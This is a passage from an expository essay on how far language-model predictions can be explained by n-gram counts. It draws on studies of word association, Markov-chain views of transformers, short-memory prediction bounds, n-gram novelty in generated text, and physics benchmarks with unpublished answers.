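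Reali and colleagues found that the network had learned to predict the next class of word. After a noun, it predicted verbs in general, including verbs that had never followed that noun in training. Pereira's hidden classes generalise in much the same way. Both results show that a model can learn the order of word classes from text alone, but the artificial grammar had no relative clauses or other nested structure.

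In 2018, Kristina Gulordava and colleagues tested subject-verb agreement in real languages, using sentences that were grammatical but made no sense. Without the nonsense, a model might choose the right verb from meaning or familiar phrases. Nonsense sentences still contain some local cues, such as ordinary function words and word endings, so an n-gram baseline is useful even on these tests.

### Association and repetition

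A neural model that beats n-gram counts on a grammar test might still depend on fairly simple relationships between words. Oh and Schuler (2023), in *Token-wise Decomposition of Autoregressive Language Model Hidden States for Analyzing Model Predictions*, investigated which earlier words most affect a transformer's predictions. They split the model's scores for the next token into a contribution from each earlier token and a remainder that belongs to none of them. To measure a word's importance, they subtracted its contribution and calculated how far the log-probability of the next word fell:

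importance = log₂ P(next word | whole context) − log₂ P(next word | context minus one word's contribution)

The split is exact for the computation that took place. But subtracting a word's contribution isn't the same as deleting the word from the text, because subtraction leaves the attention weights unchanged, and the word may have influenced them.

Using a 125-million-parameter OPT model, Oh and Schuler found the most important context word for each of 162,882 predicted words. They then used regression to see what explained its importance. For association, they used pointwise mutual information,

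PMI(x, y) = log₂ [P(x, y) / (P(x) P(y))]

which is positive when two words occur together more often than their separate frequencies would suggest. One version counted adjacent words and the other counted words in the same document. The regression also included whether the two words were grammatically connected, as a verb is to its object, and whether they referred to the same person or thing.

Association between adjacent words improved the fit most, followed by association within documents, grammatical connection and, far behind, shared reference. Through association, "wedding" helps predict "groom" and "medical" helps predict "hospital". Oh and Schuler conclude that the model relies mainly on association, and that much of its apparent use of syntax may be a by-product of this.

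The order in which they added the factors makes association look more dominant than it is, because the procedure assigns any effect that two factors share to whichever was added first. The final regression included all the factors at once. Its standardised coefficients were 1.22 and 1.29 for the two kinds of association, 1.06 for grammatical connection and only 0.12 for shared reference. Grammar therefore had a substantial effect on top of association.

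Oh and Schuler also checked whether the most important words were the grammatically connected ones. They were in 56% of cases, compared with 29% for words chosen at random from the same sentence. The match was best for adjectives and their nouns (83%) and for compounds (80%), which also tend to be strongly associated. But it was still 70% for verbs and their direct objects, which are much less strongly associated, so association doesn't seem to explain that result.

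For words that refer back to someone or something, repetition mattered more. For singular names, the most important word belonged to an earlier mention 61% of the time, and nearly 69% of these names repeated a word from an earlier mention. An induction head could produce this pattern by copying. For personal pronouns, where copying a name wouldn't help, the most important word belonged to an earlier mention only 27% of the time, compared with 37% for a rule that picks the most recent pronoun. This small English model from 2022 may not represent current ones, and no one seems to have published a repeat on a large recent model.

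Word association could also account for some success on BLiMPPI. Many of its incorrect sentences lack the word that permits the polarity item, so a rule such as "not … anymore" would be enough to choose the correct one, at any distance. A 5-gram control can't detect that rule if the words are far apart. A stricter test would keep "not" in both sentences and put it in the wrong clause of one of them:

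- The woman who was ill does not drink milk anymore.
- The woman who was not ill drinks milk anymore. (incorrect)

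## What can n-gram counts not reach?

A grammar test can rule out a 5-gram model, but it can't rule out all n-gram models, because one with a longer context might still pass. A transformer that predicts from at most K tokens is by definition an n-gram model with n = K + 1, so if the transformer passes, an n-gram model passes. Counting limits n-gram models in practice, because no corpus has enough text to fill a table of long contexts.

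### A transformer as a Markov chain

Zekri, Odonnat and colleagues (2024) formalize this equivalence in *Large Language Models as Markov Chains*. In a Markov chain, the next state depends only on the current one. Here the state is all the text in the model's window, so there is one state for every possible sequence of up to K tokens. Generating a token moves the chain to the state with that token added at the end, and once the window is full, the oldest token drops out. With two tokens in the vocabulary and a window of three, there are 2 + 4 + 8 = 14 states. Zekri and colleagues trained a small transformer with this vocabulary and window and wrote out its full 14 × 14 table of transition probabilities.

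For GPT-3, a model from 2020, a table of next-token probabilities for every full-length context would have about 10⁹⁶³² non-zero entries. GPT-3's training text had about 5 × 10¹¹ tokens, so counting could fill almost none of the entries. The network's 175 billion parameters determine all of them, so each parameter affects predictions in an enormous number of contexts. Training on "the cat chased the" therefore also changes what the model predicts after "the kitten chased the". In a table of counts, evidence from one context can't affect predictions in the other.

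Calling a transformer "just an n-gram model" is correct in this sense, but it explains nothing about what the model can do, because a transformer with random weights is also a Markov chain on the same states.

One general consequence of the equivalence is that if the model generates text for long enough, the share of time it spends in each state stops depending on the prompt. The toy model took about 300 steps to reach that point at ordinary settings, but the guaranteed rate slows as the window grows, so this may never matter for a large model. The equivalence covers only the network and its window, so it leaves out the memory of an agent that saves notes to a file and reads them later.

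### Why a short memory scores well on average

If text depends on distant context, one might expect a model with a short window to do badly. On average it doesn't have to. Sharan, Kakade and colleagues (2016), in *Prediction with a Short Memory*, proved that the best predictor limited to the last ℓ tokens satisfies

average extra cost per token ≤ I / ℓ

The extra loss is the KL divergence from the best predictor that can use the entire past. I is the mutual information between the past and the future, which is the number of bits that knowing the text before a given point saves in encoding the text after it.

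A short context window adds only a limited amount to a predictor's average loss, as a detective novel illustrates. Suppose that clues scattered through 100,000 tokens identify the culprit as the gardener, one of 32 characters. A predictor that uses the clues gives the gardener a probability near 1 when the culprit is named. One with a short window gives all 32 characters equal probability, so its loss on the name is about 5 bits higher. The name is then in its window, so it can predict the next few mentions easily. Averaged over the whole novel, the extra 5 bits come to 0.00005 bits per token.

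The proof for any text uses the same argument. Divide the text into blocks of ℓ tokens. By the definition of I, the text before a block contains at most I bits of information about the block. The chain rule of information theory divides these bits among the block's tokens. Each token's share is the information that the text before the block provides about it beyond what the preceding tokens in the block provide. The predictor's window always reaches back at least to the start of the block, so its loss on a token is at most that token's share. The losses in a block therefore add up to at most I bits, or an average of at most I/ℓ bits per token.

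Suppose I is 100 bits. A window of 1,000 tokens then guarantees an average loss within 0.1 bits per token of the best possible. However, the theorem assumes that the predictor knows the true probability of each token after each context. With a vocabulary of 50,000, estimating these probabilities by counting would require a table of about 10⁴⁶⁹⁹ contexts. Accepting an error of 1 bit per token reduces the window to 100 tokens and the table to 10⁴⁷⁰ contexts, which is still far more than a corpus of 5 × 10¹² tokens could cover.

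Sharan and colleagues also show that for some sequences, no efficient algorithm can learn to predict them from much less text than counting requires, assuming that certain logic problems are as hard as computer scientists believe. Language models do well with trillions of tokens, which suggests that natural text has regularities these sequences lack.

In natural language, I also grows with the length of the text. According to *L²M* (2025), the mutual information between neighbouring stretches of text increases as a power of their length. If it increased as the square root, for instance, stretches 100 times as long would have 10 times the mutual information, and the same guarantee would need a window 10 times as long.

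Sharan and colleagues regard their theorem as partly a negative result about average error, because that measure falls when a model correctly guesses words like "a" and "the" and hardly rises when it loses track of what the text is about. They suggest scoring models only at chosen points in a text, as a question-answering test does.

### Dependence that fades slowly

In *Criticality in Formal Languages and Statistical Physics*, Lin and Tegmark (2016) measured how much information one character gives about another at different distances. In English and French text, this mutual information falls roughly as a power of the distance. No Markov process can produce this pattern indefinitely, because its mutual information eventually either falls exponentially or levels off. In their example of a Markov process, mutual information is proportional to e^(−d/6) at distance d, so it falls by a factor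 of about 8,100 between 6 and 60 characters. Under an inverse square-root law, it would fall by a factor of only 3.2.

Nested structure is one possible source of power laws. Lin and Tegmark describe a toy grammar that starts from one symbol and repeatedly replaces every symbol with several new ones. If each round doubles the length, ten rounds produce 1,024 symbols, and the first and last are only ten rounds from a common ancestor. The information that two symbols share decays exponentially with the number of rounds separating them from their common ancestor, but that number grows only as the logarithm of their distance in the text, so the shared information decays as a power law in distance.

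A Markov process with a long enough memory could match the measured curves over any limited range. Lin and Tegmark calculate that remembering 1,000 symbols from an alphabet of four would take about 10⁶⁰² parameters. To close a bracket opened 100 characters earlier, an n-gram table would need at least 26¹⁰⁰ contexts, or about 3 × 10¹⁴¹. A transformer is also a Markov process, so it has the same limitation at distances far beyond its window. Within the window, it can apply one rule for closing brackets whatever text lies between them, while a table needs a separate entry for every possible text.

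Some of the measured dependence comes from formatting. Lin and Tegmark note that poems seem to account for most of the long-range information in their French sample, and markup for most of it in their Wikipedia sample. Two distant characters can also be correlated without any direct link, because each depends on the text between them.

Scheibner, Smith and Bialek (2025), in *Large language models and the entropy of English*, used four language models of 1 to 8 billion parameters to test how far back the next character directly depends on earlier text. If it depended only on the last R characters, a longer context would not improve a model's predictions. On C4, a collection of web text, predictions kept improving up to about 10,000 characters, or roughly 2,000 tokens. Shannon had thought that uncertainty about the next character levelled off at around 100 characters of context. It does seem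 to level off in poetry, but not in C4 or Wikipedia.

Predictions improved much more at some positions than the average suggests. With more context, a growing fraction of tokens became almost perfectly predictable, while the rest became slightly more predictable. Each effect accounted for about half of the fall in average uncertainty. If distant context reduced the surprisal of one token in a hundred from 5 bits to nearly zero, the average would fall by only 0.05 bits. The almost perfectly predictable tokens likely include names and phrases repeated from much earlier in the text. If so, counting n-grams in the prompt would also predict some of them.

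*Scaling limit of the Random Language Model* (2026) attributes the gain from long contexts to a reader becoming less uncertain about the rules a text follows as they read more of it, so the gain doesn't have to come from particular distant words. The long-term trend is uncertain because entropy estimates converge extremely slowly, as *Repeated Sequences Reveal Gaps between Large Language Models and Natural Language* (2026) points out.

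In *Learning to Learn a Language*, Carstens-Behrens and Fröhlich (2026) show how well a model can predict text by working out its rules from context. They trained a transformer with 300 million parameters on bytes generated by small random programs, with a new program for every sequence and no human language. They then gave it Wikipedia text in six languages. Its loss started at 8 bits per byte, the same as random guessing, and fell to between 0.9 and 2.4 after a million bytes. N-gram counts from its training data would be useless for predicting this text.

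Counts from the input so far are a fairer comparison. The compression program PPMd predicts each byte from such counts, using contexts of varying length. On six kinds of non-text data, the transformer needed 6 to 15% fewer bits than PPMd. For source code, it used 1.54 bits per byte and PPMd used 1.82. The advantage was smaller for DNA, where the transformer used 1.94, PPMd used 2.09 and a bigram count used 1.99. Adaptive counting therefore gets close to the transformer on some data, even though corpus counts contribute nothing.

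### How much generated text is new?

If models mostly reproduced stored sequences, their output should contain few n-grams absent from the training data. In *Evaluating n-Gram Novelty of Language Models Using Rusty-DAWG*, Merrill, Elazar and Smith (2024) measured the share of n-grams in a text that are absent from the training data, which they call n-novelty. In their small example, the corpus is "hello" and "world", the text is "lloyd", and each letter is a token. One of the five single letters is new ("y"), as are two of the four pairs ("oy" and "yd"), two of the three triples, and both four-letter sequences.

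One study generated 500 texts of 1,000 tokens each with the 12-billion-parameter Pythia model and searched the Pile for every n-gram in them. The comparison texts were Reddit posts and scientific papers written after the Pile was collected.

| Length of n-gram | New in Pythia's text | New in human text |
|---|---|---|
| 2 tokens | 8% | 5% |
| 10 tokens | 93% | 98% |
| 100 tokens | 99% | 100% |

Pythia's text has more new token pairs than human text but fewer new long sequences. Much of the long overlap is boilerplate. One 64-token sequence from the Apache software licence occurs 45,000 times in the Pile. Some of the difference may be due to genre, because the human sample consists of posts and papers, while the model could also write code.

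Larger models copied more. The average longest match ending at each token was 4.2 tokens for the smallest Pythia model and 6.2 for the largest, compared with 4.7 for the human text. How a model chose tokens mattered more than its size. When Pythia always chose the most likely token, only 69% of its 10-token sequences were new. Measured novelty therefore depends on the sampling settings as well as the model.

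An n-gram can be new without containing a new idea. Merrill and colleagues give the example of a model that writes "n-gram" four times in a row, a worthless sequence that didn't appear in a corpus they checked. Counting new n-grams can also miss copying that has been lightly edited. If someone copies a page and changes every tenth token, 90% of the page is still copied, but every 10-token sequence includes a change and will probably count as new.

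More recent models use even more unusual wording. *Why is AI-generated language so hard to understand?* compared essays by nine current models with essays by American students in grades 6 to 12, scoring both against Wikipedia. All nine models used more low-frequency n-grams than the students did, though part of the difference may reflect the students' simpler vocabulary. The study also counts "unattested" word pairs, which never occur in the reference corpus but may well occur in the models' training data. For instance, Claude Opus 5 wrote that tests were "verified red", apparently meaning that they failed on the original code.

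The study then translated the models' sentences into Japanese and back, which keeps most of the meaning but changes the wording. For almost all the current models, the retranslated sentences had fewer unattested pairs. *Why is AI-generated language so hard to understand?* takes this as evidence that more familiar wording was available for the same content. Translation tends to make any text more conventional, but the reduction was small or absent for older Llama models, so translation alone doesn't explain it. Within the Olmo 3 family, the reduction grew from the base model to the instruction-trained model to the reasoning model, which suggests that later training causes much of the unusual wording. One possible cause is pressure to be brief. In a separate experiment, a small model that lost reward for every token it used learned to leave out optional words such as "that", even in constructions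 it hadn't practised.

An n-gram that occurs in the training data isn't proof of copying either, since 95% of the pairs in the human text had occurred before. A longer match is better evidence. Merrill and colleagues assume that 90% of tokens carry at least 1.8 bits of uncertainty. A passage of 23 tokens then has about 37 bits, and the Pile has about 2³⁸ positions where it could match, so a chance match is quite possible. For 40 tokens, the probability is about one in 100 million. This calculation fails for licences and other formulaic text, where most tokens carry much less uncertainty. A match in such text can show that the model has memorised something common, but not which document it learned it from.

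### Problems with unpublished answers

Problems whose answers aren't in the training text are a better test of whether a model goes beyond that text. *TheoPhysEval* (Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) contains 50 research problems in theoretical physics, collected from experts who could typically solve one of their own in about a day or less. The answers had not been published, and most are numbers that a model couldn't guess. GPT-6 Astra, working as an agent that could search the web and run its own programs, got 49 right, and 46 without web access. Claude Opus 5.5 got 46 either way, and the weakest of the five agents got 21 with web access and 26 without.

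One problem requires finding a characteristic time of a black string, an extended relative of a black hole, in four dimensions. The closest match in the literature is a paper that works out a similar case in five dimensions, so its formulas are wrong for this problem. A solver has to change the equations, write a program to solve them numerically, and handle points where they become singular. Two of the weaker agents, Gemini 3.8 Flash and GLM 5.3, used the five-dimensional formulas anyway when they had web access. One would expect this kind of mistake from a system that relies on the longest match.

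Some experts used AI tools to solve their own problems, so Chandra and colleagues can't rule out that answers leaked into a model's training data. But in several cases they marked Astra wrong, then found an error in the expert's solution. The corrected solutions showed that Astra's answers were right, so it can't have copied them from the original solutions. Leakage is even less of a concern for open problems, which have no human solution. Chandra and colleagues mention that AI agents have solved major open problems in mathematics, including the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize problem.

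Many of the physics problems depend on formulas from specialist papers, yet the agents did nearly as well without web access. Chandra and colleagues conclude that the models have memorised much of the literature. They call the problems "turn-the-crank" because they require known techniques rather than new theories.

Other benchmarks give a more mixed picture. In *PHYRD*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) asked five models what would follow from published physics results if the theoretical conditions were different. Without access to sources, the models completely solved between 19% and 74% of the problems. In *LLMs Can Tackle High Energy Theoretical Physics, yet Gaps Remain* (2026), the strongest models score above 95% on quantum field theory, but their written reasoning doesn't always justify their correct answers. Chandra and colleagues graded only final answers, so their results don't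 show whether Astra's reasoning was sound.

In 2021, Emily Bender and colleagues compared language models to "stochastic parrots". If this means that a model can only join pieces of its training text according to how often they occur together, the physics and mathematics results show that the comparison is wrong for the best current models. Even a smoothed n-gram table can't make the correct answer likely when the calculation is new. Test scores can't show whether the models understand physics as people do.

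The results don't rule out that n-gram rules match most of a model's individual predictions. A program that solves a new equation still begins with standard import statements and contains many routine lines. The rules' top-1 predictions could therefore agree with the model's over most of the solution and differ at the few tokens where the model changes the dimension from five to four. The results also don't rule out that models do better on common facts and tasks than on rare ones.

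### Rules over categories

Nguyen's suggestion that models apply rules to categories instead of tokens also remains possible. *Understanding Transformers via N-gram Statistics* proposes distributional categories, which group words by the contexts they occur in. "Cat" and "kitten" would share a category, and evidence about one would count for the other, as with the hidden classes in Pereira's bigram model.

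Categories leave far fewer probabilities to estimate, but categories as broad as Pereira's 16 classes lose important distinctions, such as which surname follows "Barack". They also don't solve the problem of distance, since 16 categories still allow about 10¹²⁰⁴ contexts of 1,000 tokens. A successful set of rules would need categories at several levels of detail and a way to skip irrelevant text.

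For the black string, the relevant category would be something like "the number of dimensions in this equation", and the rule would have to say how the equation changes with that number, which is closer to algebra than to counting. This could still be called a rule over categories, but if any property of the context can be a category, the suggestion fits every possible model and predicts nothing. Nguyen expects that a correct and compact set of rules would be difficult to find, if one exists.
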